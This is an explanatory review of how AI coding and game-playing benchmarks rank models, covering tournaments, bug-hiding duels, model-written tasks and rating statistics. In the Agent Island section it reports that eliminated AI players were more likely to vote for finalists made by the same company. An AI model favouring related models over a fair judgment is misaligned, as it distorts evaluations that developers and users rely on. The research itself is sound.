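| o3 | 1343 | 1357 | 1348 | 1576 | 1277 | 1338 | 1309 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1223 | 1253 | 1339 | 1111 | 1233 | 1033 | 1361 |
| GPT-5 mini | 1200 | 1369 | 926 | 1185 | 1429 | 1217 | 1092 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1125 | 1115 | 1043 | 1186 | 978 | 1315 | 1044 |
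| Grok Code Fast 1 | 1004 | 833 | 1170 | 824 | 886 | 1033 | 1016 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 952 | 860 | 929 | 784 | 945 | 890 | 1057 |

The ratings divide the models into clear groups, with a gap of 120 points between the third- and fourth-ranked models, but they don't show which model is best. The public leaderboard on the CodeClash website, whose figures differ slightly, rates Sonnet 4.5 at 1385 ± 18 and GPT-5 at 1366 ± 17. The 19-point gap is smaller than its combined margin of error of about 25, so a rating scale with no upper limit can still fail to separate the top models.

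An evaluator can narrow these margins by running more tournaments, which takes computing time but no new tasks. This is an advantage over OWE-Bench, where narrowing the margins depends mainly on experts writing new tasks. But more tournaments in the same six games don't show how the models would do in other games.

The models' ranking depends heavily on the choice of games. Sonnet 4.5 leads overall but is fourth in poker, 351 points behind GPT-5. GPT-5 mini is second in poker but last in Core War, though only three points behind Qwen3-Coder.

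Core War also determines which model leads overall. A simple average of the arena ratings puts Sonnet 4.5 about 30 points ahead of GPT-5 with all six games, but about 50 points behind without Core War. The Core War ratings deserve some caution, though. When Yang and colleagues had Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro play the game with access to each other's code, GPT-5 won 74.6% of its rounds and Sonnet 4.5 won 53.2%. They report that the order was the same as in the normal setting, which is hard to reconcile with Sonnet 4.5's 442-point lead in the table.

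All eight models on CodeClash's leaderboard date from 2025, and no others had been added by March 2026. A competition could plausibly continue to distinguish stronger models from weaker ones as they all improve, but CodeClash has not yet tested this on a second generation of models.

### Recovery after a loss

A 15-round tournament also measures whether a model can learn from its losses. Sonnet 4.5 won 71% of its rounds overall but less than a third of those that followed a loss. o3 won 65% overall and 26% after a loss. After five losses in a row, Sonnet 4.5 won the next round less than 15% of the time, and every other model did so less than 10% of the time.

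Part of this drop would occur even if losing had no effect on a model, because models lose mostly to strong opponents. Suppose a model faces weak and strong opponents equally often, and wins 95% of its rounds against the weak ones and 47% against the strong ones. It wins 71% overall, like Sonnet 4.5. But 91% of its losses are to strong opponents, so it wins only 51% of the rounds that follow a loss. Sonnet 4.5's actual figure is much lower, which suggests that it does have difficulty adapting, although a more uneven mix of opponents could explain more of the drop.

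The models' work between rounds supports the less flattering explanation. Yang and colleagues had GPT-5 read the records of each edit phase and answer three questions. On a sample of 100, its answers matched the majority view of three human reviewers 88% to 94% of the time. For every model outside the Claude Sonnet family, more than 65% of rounds included edits that nothing in the logs or tests justified. In BattleSnake, Sonnet 4.5 gave an unsupported reason for losing in 46% of rounds, often after reading only the first lines of a log, which didn't reach the decisive moment. Only Sonnet 4.5 tested its changes in more than half of rounds.

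Good habits didn't reliably lead to wins, though. o3 made unjustified edits in almost 80% of rounds and tested its changes in only about one in five, yet it finished third. Seeing the opponent's code didn't help much either. In the Core War experiment, Sonnet 4.5 looked at its opponents' code in 99.3% of rounds and won slightly fewer rounds than before, while GPT-5 looked in 12.8% and won 7.8 percentage points more.

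### Human-written opponents

Yang and colleagues also had models play against programs written by people. They collected 58 published programs for RobotRumble and 264 for Core War, played every pair against each other, and ranked the programs by Elo rating. A model starts with the weakest program's code and moves up the ranking one opponent at a time, keeping its code from one opponent to the next.

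The model plays seven rounds against each opponent. To advance, it must win the last round and a minimum number of rounds in total, which is four according to the paper's main text but three according to its appendix. The model's score is the rank of the highest opponent it beat in the best of five attempts.

| Model | RobotRumble rank (of 58) | RobotRumble Elo | Core War rank (of 264) | Core War Elo |
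|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 43 | 1423 | 205 | 1641 |
| GPT-5 | 51 | 1293 | 201 | 1199 |
| GPT-5 mini | 57 | 1092 | 260 | 926 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54 | 1044 | 233 | 1043 |

The appendix orders the human programs from weakest to strongest, so a higher rank should be better. On that reading, GPT-5 mini would have beaten all but one of the RobotRumble programs and all but four of the Core War programs. The models' order would also be nearly the reverse of their order in the arena ratings, although Yang and colleagues call the two rankings broadly consistent. This reading also conflicts with their conclusion that a substantial gap remains between models and human experts.

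If rank 1 is the strongest program instead, the two orders mostly agree, and the best models would have passed 16 of the 58 RobotRumble programs and 64 of the 264 Core War programs, or about a quarter of each ladder. The paper's definitions support the first reading and its other results support the second, so the ranks can't be used to measure the gap between models and people. No model finished either ladder on either reading. Yang and colleagues also report that Sonnet 4.5 won no rounds against an expert's program, but newer models may well do better.

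A ladder's opponents don't improve, so it lacks one advantage of competition. But it is cheaper to run and removes the variation that comes from opponents rewriting their code. With 264 opponents, it can also separate models over a much wider range of ability than a single pass mark can.

### Improving while the opponents improve

A model that keeps winning half its matches may have stopped improving, or it may be improving as fast as its rivals. Fu and colleagues' benchmark, CATArena, distinguishes the two by keeping every old program. Its agents write programs for Gomoku (five in a row), Texas Hold'em, chess and bridge over four rounds. After each round, every agent can read the others' code and the match logs. At the end, the programs from all four rounds play in one tournament. With six agents, that makes 24 programs per game.

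Let G₁ be the average score of an agent's first program in this tournament, and G₂, G₃ and G₄ those of its later programs. The agent's global learning score is

L = (G₂ + G₃ + G₄)/3 − G₁

If the first program scores 0.60 and the later ones score 0.50, 0.55 and 0.45, then L is −0.10, so the agent's revisions made its program worse on average. A second measure, counter-adaptation, compares how an agent's new program and its previous one perform against the programs that its rivals submitted in the previous round. An agent can do well on this measure by finding a weakness in those programs, even if the change makes its own program weaker against everyone else.

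Revisions often made programs worse. Six models used the same simple harness in all four games under standard rules, and the learning score was negative in 13 of the 24 model-game pairs. In Gomoku, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote one of the best first programs, but its later ones scored 0.447 lower on average. None of the six models improved at chess, while five had positive learning scores in Hold'em.

If agents can read each other's code, they can all copy the winner, which makes their programs more alike and the later rounds less useful for ranking the models. Fu and colleagues found that most agents learned from the previous round's code and that their programs increasingly chose the same moves, especially in Hold'em. CodeClash avoids this by hiding the opponent's code in its main experiment.

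### Games that models already know

People have published many programs that play chess, poker and Core War, and a model may have seen some of them in training. Peng and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that memorized code is less useful in a competition, because it has to fit the arena's interface, run within the time limit and cope with many different opponents. These requirements probably protect against copying a fixed answer, but a model that remembers a strong general strategy still has an advantage.

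Changing the rules is a more direct safeguard. CATArena has a variant of each game, such as chess with a shuffled starting position or Hold'em with some cards removed and some hand ranks swapped. In standard Hold'em, Claude Sonnet 4's first programs scored 0.58 and GPT-5's scored 0.16. Under the changed rules, Claude's score fell to 0.13 and GPT-5's rose to 0.87. Memorized strategies could explain the reversal, but so could chance, since Fu and colleagues ran each tournament only four times.

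Builders can also add new games. By July 2026, the CodeClash repository listed nine arenas, including new ones that simulate supply-chain negotiations and the defense of a computer network. An arena needs little code, so evaluators could regularly replace familiar games with new ones, although ratings from different sets of games would be harder to compare.

New games may be necessary because developers can now train models on this kind of task. In January 2026, Yang and colleagues released a separate set of nine arenas for training. These include three of CATArena's four games (chess, Gomoku and bridge) and two sequels to Halite, one of CodeClash's test games. *Coaching Qwen3 Coder 30B to Think Like a CodeClash Arena Agent* (2026) draws on records of the original tournaments. A model trained on such material could earn a higher rating without becoming a better programmer in general.

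### Newer agents against built-in opponents

Huang and Xiao tested much newer models on more complex games. An agent receives a description of a game, a way to send it commands, and an empty file. It has one session to write a program that plays the game, with no example code and no stated time limit. The researchers save every version of the program and later test it on maps or random starting conditions that the agent hasn't seen.

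The games are an unpublished roguelike (a game of exploration with randomly generated levels), StarCraft II and a free version of Civilization. In the two strategy games, the opponents are the built-in computer players. The strongest in StarCraft II, Cheater: Insane, has advantages that the rules don't allow ordinary players.

| Test | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Roguelike | 84.8% | 97.9% |
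| StarCraft II, Elite opponent | 59% | 92% |
| StarCraft II, Cheater: Insane opponent | 0% | 69% |
| Civilization, one normal opponent | 4.7% | 100% |

Claude Opus 4.8, an earlier model than either, scored 39.0% on the roguelike and never beat the Elite opponent. These results support using opponents that improve, because a built-in opponent's strength is fixed. The hardest Civilization setting that Huang and Xiao tried was almost unbeatable for one model, but Astra won every game on it. If a later model does too, the two will have the same score, but matches between their programs could still show which is better.

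A program that beats one opponent may fail badly against a stronger one. The programs Astra developed against the Elite opponent won at most one of six games at the Insane level. The best program it developed against Cheater: Insane won 59 of 60 games across all ten difficulty levels. The opponent an agent practices against therefore affects how good its program becomes.

The newer agents also investigate their failures far better than the models in CodeClash did. In one StarCraft II session, an agent noticed that its program had won only just before the time limit. It replayed the game with extra logging and found that the program's army was wandering around the map with no record of where the enemy's buildings were. After the agent added a systematic search, the program won the same scenario in 67% less game time, and later won 14 of 16 games in the final test.

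Skill at finding such faults doesn't guarantee a strong program. In one Civilization session, GPT-5.6 Sol tried about 300 versions over about 190 hours, but its final program lost all 16 test games. The final programs from two other sessions with the same model and settings won 12 and 16 games. Because results vary this much between sessions, ranking models on one session each would be very unreliable.

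Many agents also tested their final programs poorly. In 65 of the 91 roguelike sessions that the agent ended itself, its last test used only starting conditions it had already used. Huang and Xiao tried giving agents fresh test conditions partway through a session. Of the twelve pairs of sessions they started, nine finished, and in all nine the agent with fresh conditions produced the better program, by an average of 12.4 percentage points.

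## The case for letting models set each other's tasks

Opponents in a *CodeClash* tournament can improve, but people still choose the games. Most coding benchmarks depend even more on people, who write the tasks or collect them from the history of real projects. *SWE-Duel* argues that relying on people limits how hard the tasks can get. Some benchmarks regularly collect new issues from GitHub, which guards against contamination, but these come from the same kind of everyday work as the old ones, so they aren't any harder. If the models under test write the tasks, better models can write harder ones, and no model can have trained on a task that didn't exist before the test.

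In *MathDuels* (2026), Xu, Jin and colleagues have models write mathematics problems for each other. They trace the format to a 1535 contest in which the Italian mathematicians Niccolò Tartaglia and Antonio Maria Fior each set the other thirty problems. Tartaglia solved all thirty he was given, and Fior solved none.

A model competing against another has a reason to set impossible tasks, because its opponent is certain to fail them. Each task therefore has to be hard, solvable, and checkable without a human answer to settle disputes. The simplest way to prove that a task is solvable is for its author to solve it, but requiring this rules out any task beyond the author's ability.

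### How SWE-Duel builds a task

SWE-Duel, published in October 2026, accepts that limit. One agent, called Red, writes a pull request (a proposed change to a project's code) that adds a feature with a hidden bug. The other, Blue, reviews the change as if it came from an ordinary contributor, and its instructions don't mention a bug.

Red writes the task in three sessions, each of which starts without any memory of the one before:

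1. Red picks a part of the project, adds a feature and writes a specification and feature tests. The feature tests and the project's existing tests must all pass.
2. A fresh session receives the specification and the working feature. It hides a bug in the code and writes bug tests, which must pass on the working version and fail on the buggy one. All the other tests must still pass on the buggy version.
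3. Another fresh session receives only what Blue will see: the project, the specification, the buggy change and the feature tests. It must repair the bug well enough to pass all three sets of tests, again without a hint that a bug exists.

Red gets five attempts per task. If they all fail, it has no task for that project, and its opponents win those turns automatically.

The working feature from the first session replaces the human answer. The bug tests pass on that version and fail on the next, so they must detect something that changed between the two. The third session shows that a reviewer can find and fix the bug from the material provided.

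Blue wins only if its revised code passes the existing tests, the feature tests and the hidden bug tests. If Blue deletes the feature, the feature tests fail, and if it approves the change as it stands, the bug tests fail.

### One bug, from hiding to repair

One task is to add a `get_or_create` method to a cache in SQLAlchemy, a Python library for working with databases. The cache stores recently used values. The method takes a key and a creator function. If the cache already has a value for the key, the method should return it. Otherwise, it should run the creator, store the result and return it.

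The buggy version looks up the key in the cache and treats a result of None, Python's marker for "nothing", as a sign that the key is missing. But a program can store None on purpose. When it has, the method runs the creator unnecessarily, then looks in the cache again, finds the stored None and returns it. The caller gets the right value, so the bug is easy to miss, but the creator may have done something harmful, such as changing the cache.

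SQLAlchemy's 18,020 existing tests all predate the method, and the feature tests also pass on the buggy version. The buggy version fails the hidden bug test, which stores `None` under a key, calls `get_or_create` and checks that the creator never ran.

Red repaired the bug in its third session, so the task entered the tournament. One opponent that solved it changed the first step to look up the cache's internal entry for the key, which exists even when the value inside it is None. Its version passed all three sets of tests.

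### The tournament

The researchers entered 11 participants, each a model paired with a harness, and asked each to create one task in each of 15 open-source projects. In a match, each side tries to repair the other's 15 tasks, so the 50 matches had 30 turns each and 1,500 in total. The table lists eight of the participants in order of final rating. mini-swe-agent is a minimal harness that works with any model, while Codex CLI and Claude Code are OpenAI's and Anthropic's own harnesses.

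| Participant | Tasks accepted (of 15) | Turns won as author | Opponents' bugs repaired | 95% interval for rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, Codex CLI | 13 | 11.3% | 98.3% | 1–5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, mini-swe-agent | 15 | 27.3% | 85.7% | 1–6 |
| GPT-5.5, mini-swe-agent | 13 | 10.4% | 96.4% | 1–7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, mini-swe-agent | 15 | 18.5% | 89.9% | 1–7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Code | 15 | 7.3% | 83.9% | 7–9 |
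| Nemotron 3 Ultra, mini-swe-agent | 7 | 6.7% | 75.6% | 8–11 |
| MiniMax M3, mini-swe-agent | 5 | 2.0% | 70.5% | 8–11 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, mini-swe-agent | 10 | 2.7% | 61.8% | 9–11 |

GPT-5.5 with Codex CLI came first because it was the best at repairing bugs. Claude Opus 4.8 with mini-swe-agent was the best at hiding them, which put it second. The same Claude model won far fewer turns as an author when it ran in Claude Code, so skill at writing tasks seems to depend on the harness as well as the model. A separate comparison of the three harnesses, using other models, was too small to show which is best.

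The rank intervals are wide, and no participant is statistically distinguishable from the one directly below it. One reason is that Blue won 85% of the 1,219 turns that had a task and automatically won the 281 that didn't. The author wins fewer than four of the 30 turns in a match on average, so one or two bugs can decide the result.

A single task can also have a large effect on the rankings. When the researchers rated individual turns and left out the automatic wins, Nemotron 3 Ultra rose from ninth place to third. Nine of its ten wins as an author came from one task, about a security check that certain web addresses could bypass. The change's documentation described one behavior, while its visible tests seemed to support another. Eight of the nine losing solvers examined the faulty condition, and five of them reported it as a minor problem with the documentation. The researchers count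 it as a real bug, but the task resembles the SWE-bench tasks whose hidden tests depended on a decision the agent couldn't see.

Valid repairs seem to fail the bug tests only rarely. Two of the researchers checked 50 of the 158 turns that Blue lost only because of those tests. Blue had missed the bug in 45 of them, a valid repair had failed the tests in three, and two were unclear.

### Placing a late entrant

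Red's tasks go into a bank, so all its opponents face the same ones. To join a finished tournament of M participants, a newcomer writes its own tasks and plays only ⌈log₂ M⌉ + 1 matches. With ten participants, that is five matches instead of ten. The newcomer's opponents are chosen with a sampling rule borrowed from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on chatbots' answers.

The researchers tested this by adding Gemini 3.1 Pro, which drew one match, lost four and finished last. Adding it cost $243, compared with an estimated $379 for a full set of matches, and the order of the other ten models didn't change.

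A newcomer much stronger than the other models, however, would be harder to assess than a weak one. It would repair nearly all the old tasks, as GPT-5.5 already does, so most of the evidence of its extra strength would have to come from the tasks it wrote itself. The old tasks also lose their protection against contamination once they are public. The researchers recommend writing a new bank of tasks for each replication, which anyone can do with SWE-Duel's public toolkit.

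### Do stronger models write harder tasks?

The tournament can't test this directly, because its participants differ in more than strength. So the researchers had three successive versions of GLM write tasks for the same projects with the same harness. DeepSeek V4 Pro then tried each task once.

| Author | Tasks | DeepSeek V4 Pro's failures |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 12 | 1 (8.3%) |
| GLM-5.2 | 13 | 0 |
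| GLM-5.3 | 14 | 6 (42.9%) |

The two older versions together beat the solver on one task in 25 (4.0%). A difference this large between GLM-5.3 and the older versions would be unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.005). GLM-5.3 wrote more tasks about security flaws, but that doesn't explain the gap, since it beat the solver on five of its seven security tasks and the older versions beat it on none of their six. GLM-5.1 also failed GLM-5.3's tasks in 7 of 14 turns, and GLM-5.2 failed them in 4 of 14.

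The researchers call this evidence "preliminary", which is fair, since it comes from only 39 tasks from one family of models. The 95% interval for GLM-5.3's rate runs from 21% to 67%, and the rate did not increase from GLM-5.1 to GLM-5.2.

*MathDuels* found a similar pattern in mathematics. At least one of the three best earlier solvers failed on 27.6% of the problems written by the two newest models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, compared with 8.0% of the other models' problems. But GPT-5.4 also judged whether disputed problems were valid and which answer was correct, so this result is less independent than one from running code. For 39% of the valid problems, every solver got the right answer, so those problems were too easy to show differences between solvers.

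Comparing models from different companies gives weaker support. The researchers had GLM-5.2 attempt all 134 tasks in the tournament. It failed on 4 of the 15 tasks written by Claude Opus 4.8 with mini-swe-agent, but on 1 of the 13 written by the best solver, GPT-5.5 with Codex CLI. These numbers are small, but they are consistent with the tournament result that being good at finding bugs doesn't make a model good at hiding them. Task difficulty will therefore keep pace with solving ability only if models also get better at writing tasks.

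### The limit set by the repair check

However good a model is at hiding bugs, to win a turn it needs one that it can find again and its opponent can't. If all the leading models repair nearly everything, few such bugs will be left, and two models with the same blind spots can't exploit those blind spots against each other. The researchers acknowledge that the arena could saturate in this way.

The limit is not exact, because one lucky repair is enough to admit a task. The researchers repeated the repair check three times on 44 of the tasks. The models that wrote the tasks succeeded in 91.7% of these runs and failed all three on only one task. The check therefore mostly admits bugs that their author can repair reliably. A bug that its author can repair only half the time would be rejected half the time, although it might test a strong opponent better.

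The researchers suggest two remedies. One is to use larger and more complex projects, which would have more places to hide a bug. The other is to give the repair session a hint that a bug exists, or what type it is. A successful repair would still show that the bug is fixable, but an author could then use bugs that it wouldn't have noticed without the hint.

Another option is to have the model that writes a task prove it is solvable by supplying an answer. In *The Token Games* (Henniger and Poesia, 2026), models write short Python functions that return true or false. The writer must supply an input that makes the function return true, and its opponent must find one. The writer can choose the answer first and build the puzzle around it, so it doesn't have to solve the puzzle itself.

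This gives authors much more power. GPT-5.4 defeated its opponents in 60.4% of its turns as an author, more than twice the best rate in SWE-Duel. But puzzles built backward from an answer can be hard for uninteresting reasons. The strongest authors favored hashes and ciphers, which scramble data in ways that are easy to compute but very hard to reverse. About 48% of GPT-5.4's puzzles involved hashing. GPT-5.4 finished 301 Elo points ahead of GPT-5.5 even though the two were almost equally good at solving puzzles, so most of its lead came from writing puzzles.

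Henniger and Poesia also had each model retry its own puzzles without its notes. GPT-5.4 solved 332 (77%) of the 431 puzzles with which it had beaten an opponent, so a repair check like SWE-Duel's would have kept most of its winning puzzles. The limit such a check imposes may matter little while one model is clearly ahead, but much more when the leaders are close.

### Letting the computer find the answer

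A model can set a question without knowing the answer if a computer can work it out. In *SKATE, a Scalable Tournament Eval* (Gould, Mlodozeniec and Brown, 2025), models write a piece of code and ask what it will output. Running the code gives the correct answer. The model setting the question also supplies nine wrong answers. The solver gets the question several times, each time choosing between the correct answer and a different selection of three wrong ones. A similarity check rejects questions too close to the same model's earlier ones, so it can't keep repeating one trick.

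In the main game, six models each had 50 rounds to set questions. They often misjudged the difficulty, and Claude Haiku 3.5 wrote no questions that it could reliably answer itself. When Gould and colleagues counted only questions that the model setting them could answer, most of the other models did better on their own questions than on average. This bias helps a model show its strengths, but it also makes a ranking depend on which models wrote the questions.

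SKATE also provides evidence that weaker models can write tasks hard enough to test stronger ones. Four weaker models set questions that reliably separated two stronger ones, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Claude Sonnet 4. This is possible because a model doesn't have to be able to answer a question to write it. The test used only two stronger models, though, and such questions are useless for testing coding agents, which can run the code to get the answer.

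### Keeping the human-written issues

*SwingArena* (2025), by Xu, Xiong and colleagues, published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, lets the models decide less. It uses 400 GitHub issues, 100 in each of four programming languages. One model writes a fix, and the other writes a test to expose a fault in it. The first model earns a point if its fix passes every test and loses one if it doesn't. The second earns a point if the fix fails its test, but loses one if the human developer's fix also fails it.

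The developer's fix shows that the task is solvable and protects against impossible tests, so neither model has to prove that it can solve the task. But the fix also serves as a partial answer key, so a test that correctly exposes a mistake in the developer's code would lose a point. Because people write the issues, stronger models can make the tests more demanding but can't make the underlying problems harder.

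The results don't show that the models' tests made the tasks much harder. Across the 16 pairings of four models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, the model writing the fix won between 89% and 100% of the time. Even these figures are doubtful, because the fixes passed only 54% to 68% of the projects' own checks on average, and a winning fix is supposed to pass all of them.

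## Whether scores stay comparable as models and environments change

Scores from different years are comparable when a benchmark's tasks stay fixed, because every model faced the same problems. In competitions, the opponents change, and sometimes the games do too, so a model's rating can fall just because stronger rivals have arrived. A competition may therefore keep separating new models from old ones but no longer show how much models have improved.

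### Whether a relative rating can saturate

Murphy argues that Agent Island, a seven-player game, is unlikely to saturate because a new model can always outperform the current leader. In each of five rounds, the players talk privately in pairs, make a pitch to the group and vote one player out. The last two players then make a final pitch, and the five eliminated players choose the winner.

The rating method gives each player a positive skill λ. A player's chance of winning is its share of the total skill in the game:

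P(i wins) = λᵢ / (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ₇)

GPT-5.5 came first with a skill of 5.64. Against six players with a skill of 1, it would win 5.64/11.64, or 48%, of its games. It won 68 of 152, or 45%. GPT-5.2 came second with 3.10, and GPT-5.5 would beat it 64% of the time in a two-player game. The models behind the leader are much closer together. GPT-5.2 would beat third-placed GPT-5.3-Codex only 52% of the time.

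The game clearly separated the leading model from the rest. But Murphy acknowledges that if new models stop improving at the game, the best ones will beat each other about equally often and the benchmark will saturate.

These skills are relative, like Elo ratings, so the 5.64 can't show how much better GPT-5.5 is than a model from a different pool.

### Unbeaten players and solved games

Relative ratings can also fail at the top of a ranking, because an undefeated competitor's best-fitting rating is infinite, as *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) explains. If A has beaten C in all ten of their games, the probability of that record keeps rising with A's rating lead, from 39% at 400 points to 91% at 800 and 99% at 1,200.

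If A and B have each won all ten of their games against C, the results can't show which of the two is stronger until they play each other. The exact condition for finite, unique ratings dates from 1957. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) states that a chain of wins must lead from every competitor to every other. A competitor that never loses violates this condition, because no chain leads to it.

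Evaluators can get a finite rating by adding an assumption. *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails* (2014) adjusts the table of wins and losses so that the condition always holds. Murphy assumes each model has an average skill of 1 before it plays, then updates the estimate from its results. GPT-5.4 Pro lost its only game and still got a rating of 0.89, with a 95% interval from 0.02 to 3.35. Under such an assumption, a model that has beaten weak opponents 100 times ranks above one that has beaten the same opponents ten times, although neither has lost.

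Some games limit how far players can improve. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind and Kaggle run Game Arena, where language models play ten games against one another. The models choose moves themselves instead of writing programs to play, so the results measure play rather than coding. Competitions between programs face the same rating problems, however.

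Two of the ten games, checkers and Four in a Row, have known perfect strategies. Two perfect players would draw every game of checkers. In Four in a Row the first player can force a win, so they would each win half their games if they took turns going first. They would have equal ratings in both games, and no later model could do better against them.

Today's models don't seem to have reached perfect play in Four in a Row. Gemini 4 Carbon leads Gemini 4 Argon by 87 points, which corresponds to winning about 62% of the games between them. In checkers, the top three models are within 56 points of each other and their error margins overlap, but this could mean they are similarly skilled rather than playing perfectly.

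Moving first can also be an advantage in unsolved games. In Dark Hex, a board game with hidden stones, the first player won 61.6% of 2,424 games. A model that started more often would look stronger than it is, so Game Arena has each pair of models play in both orders from the same random starting conditions.

### Cycles and near-copies

Suppose A beats B in 90% of games, B beats C in 90%, C beats A in 90%, and every pair plays equally often. Elo rates all three players equally, but adding a copy of one of them can make Elo falsely rank one player first.

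Now add an exact copy of C, which wins half its games against the original. B has one more opponent that it usually beats, and A has one more that usually beats it. Fitting the ratings again gives:

| Player | Rating with one C | Rating with two Cs |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −72 |
| B | 0 | +72 |
| C | 0 | 0 |

The pool has changed, though no individual player has, and B now leads A by 144 points. The formula therefore predicts that B will win 70% of their games, but B actually wins 10%.

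Adding copies of an agent can distort Elo ratings even when the agents don't beat each other in a cycle. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 52% of the time, and A beats C 90% of the time. With one copy of each agent, a fitted Elo model predicts that A beats C about 78% of the time. With ten copies of B, the prediction falls to 63%, because the many close games with B outweigh the few lopsided ones between A and C.

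Near-copies are common because companies release several versions of a model and developers borrow each other's ideas. In CATArena, agents could read their rivals' code, and their programs grew more alike. In Agent Island, related models can also help each other. Murphy found that eliminated players were 8.3 percentage points more likely to vote for a finalist made by the same company. The effect was 15.7 points for OpenAI finalists and 3.7 points for Anthropic finalists, though the Anthropic effect was not statistically significant. A company might therefore raise its best model's rating by entering more of its other models.

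Other rating methods solve parts of the problem. Multidimensional Elo gives each player several numbers. *Deviation Ratings* (2025) notes that this may capture cycles, but Lanctot and colleagues point out that copies of a player can still distort the ratings. They propose treating each game or task as a voter that ranks the agents, and combining the votes with a rule whose result isn't changed by adding near-copies of an agent. One such rule, maximal lotteries, also identifies groups of agents that beat each other in a cycle. But these rules use only the rankings, so they don't measure how much better one agent is than another.

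Repeated tasks cause a similar problem. *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Liu, Gemp and colleagues, 2025) simulates developers who keep adding models designed to top an Elo ranking. The new models increasingly specialized in the skill the test prompts covered most. The paper proposes deriving ratings instead from a game in which one player chooses the prompt and two others choose the models. Duplicate prompts and models don't affect these ratings, and new models in the simulation kept a wider range of skills under them.

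### How Game Arena keeps a running scale

Game Arena, a competition that grew from 23 models to 39 by November 2026, preserves some comparability as models are added. Plomecka and colleagues combine results from its ten games into one Bradley–Terry rating and give each game the same total weight, so bargaining, with 28,326 recorded matches, and chess, with 8,838, each count for a tenth of the evidence.

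Playing every pair equally often would take too many matches, so a scheduler directs new matches to pairs whose ranking is still in doubt. It estimates the probability that each pair is ranked correctly. If that probability is 95% or lower, the pair keeps its full quota, which in most games is 20 matches in each playing order. The quota falls to 78% of its full size when the probability reaches 98%, and to 49% when it reaches 99%. Matches resume if later results make the ranking less certain. Pairs within 40 Elo points of each other used 95.6% of their quota, while pairs at least 500 points apart used 15.5%.

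The scheduler played 147,015 matches instead of 384,200, or 61.7% fewer. That figure needs correcting because the scheduler counted each match in the two team games as four results, which made its estimates seem certain too early. In the other eight games, which the error didn't affect, the reduction was 61.9%. If every scheduled pair in the team games had played its full quota, the total reduction would still have been 53.3%. Plomecka and colleagues project that a corrected scheduler would have played 58.9% fewer matches. All these figures depend on quotas that the researchers set without a statistical calculation.

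They also tested the scheduler on records from an earlier chess tournament in which 18 models had played all 6,120 possible matches under the quota. The scheduler used 1,462 of those matches and put 98.9% of pairs in the same order as the full tournament, compared with 97.9% when the same number of matches was spread evenly. But its ratings were slightly less accurate, with a typical error of 36.2 points against 34.1 for the even spread. That is a drawback for tracking progress, which requires measuring how far ahead one model is of another.

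Game Arena keeps its scale steady by fixing the average rating of 15 submissions that haven't changed since the first release. The first release instead set the weakest model to zero, so adding a weaker one would have raised every other rating. Fixing the average lets a rating keep its meaning over time. For example, Gemini 4 Carbon's rating of 424 is 259 points above the average of the 15, so it would beat an opponent rated at that average about 82% of the time.

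This fixes only the average, and individual models' scores still change. As the pool grew, GPT-5.5 fell from 310.6 to 283.6 with the same submission, while GPT-5.4 mini rose by 19.2 points. The order of the 15 models relative to one another was much steadier. Only two of their 105 pairs switched places, and no model moved by more than one rank.

One cause of such shifts is that models aren't equally good at every game. Gemini 4 Carbon is first overall but last in Dots and Boxes. A single rating averages over these differences, so it depends on which opponents a model has played and how often. Plomecka and colleagues simulated removing each model and adding it back with most of its matches against close opponents. The top three models fell 61 to 71 points below their usual ratings, and random variation explained almost none of the drop. These drops are about as large as Gemini 4 Carbon's 63-point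 lead over second place.

Changes to the harness affect ratings more. Eight of the original models were moved to an updated harness, and their ratings rose by 21 to 101 points. Claude Opus 4.6 gained the most, from 45.6 to 146.9. No unchanged model moved by more than 27 points, so most of Opus's gain probably came from the harness. Game Arena sensibly treats each updated model as a new submission and leaves it out of the fixed average.

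The connection between old and new models' scores can also weaken as old models stop playing. In October, Game Arena stopped scheduling matches for six models, including three of the 15 in the fixed average. Their old matches still count, but they never played Gemini 4 Carbon or Claude Fable 5.2, so the newest models are connected to them only through other opponents. This is less of a problem for program competitions such as CodeClash, because an evaluator can store a program and keep using it as an opponent after the model that wrote it is retired.

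Even with 147,015 matches, only 11 of the 38 pairs of neighbors in the ranking differ significantly.

### Absolute scores and dated anchors

Absolute scores don't depend on opponents, but they are comparable over time only if the baseline and reference stay fixed. Dong and colleagues therefore attach a date to both and measure them again on the machine that runs the new programs.

A faster computer would raise a program's score unless the baseline and reference were timed again on the same machine. Suppose the baseline takes 100 seconds, the reference takes 25, and a model's program takes 50, which earns 0.5 on the logarithmic scale. On a machine twice as fast, the same program takes 25 seconds and would score 1 against the old timings. Rerunning the baseline and reference on the new machine gives 50 and 12.5 seconds, which returns the score to 0.5. The correction is exact only if the new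 machine speeds up all three programs by the same factor.

When the tasks change too, running the same agents on the old and new versions can link their scores. Dong and colleagues split ALE-Bench into an old half and a harder new half, then linked them by re-running only three reference agents. The link's accuracy was within 1 to 3 points of what they got by re-running every old model. They don't define the accuracy measure, so those points can't be read as a margin of error on a model's score. The result is encouraging evidence that re-running a few agents can mostly replace re-running all of them, but both halves came from one benchmark, and a real replacement may differ more from the old version.

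Percentiles depend on which models are in the pool, even though they look like absolute scores. Suppose a pool has ten models, and X does better than Y on one task and worse on another. Four models fall between them on the first task, which puts X 40 percentile points ahead. Two fall between them on the second, which puts Y 20 points ahead, so X has the higher average. Ten more models then join, and six of them fall between X and Y on the second task but none do on the first. X's lead on the first task shrinks to 4/20, or 20 points, while Y's lead on the second grows to 8/20, or 40 points. Y now has the higher average, although neither model changed. Dong and colleagues found that adding or removing models on ALE-Bench reversed the order of up to a third of the pairs.

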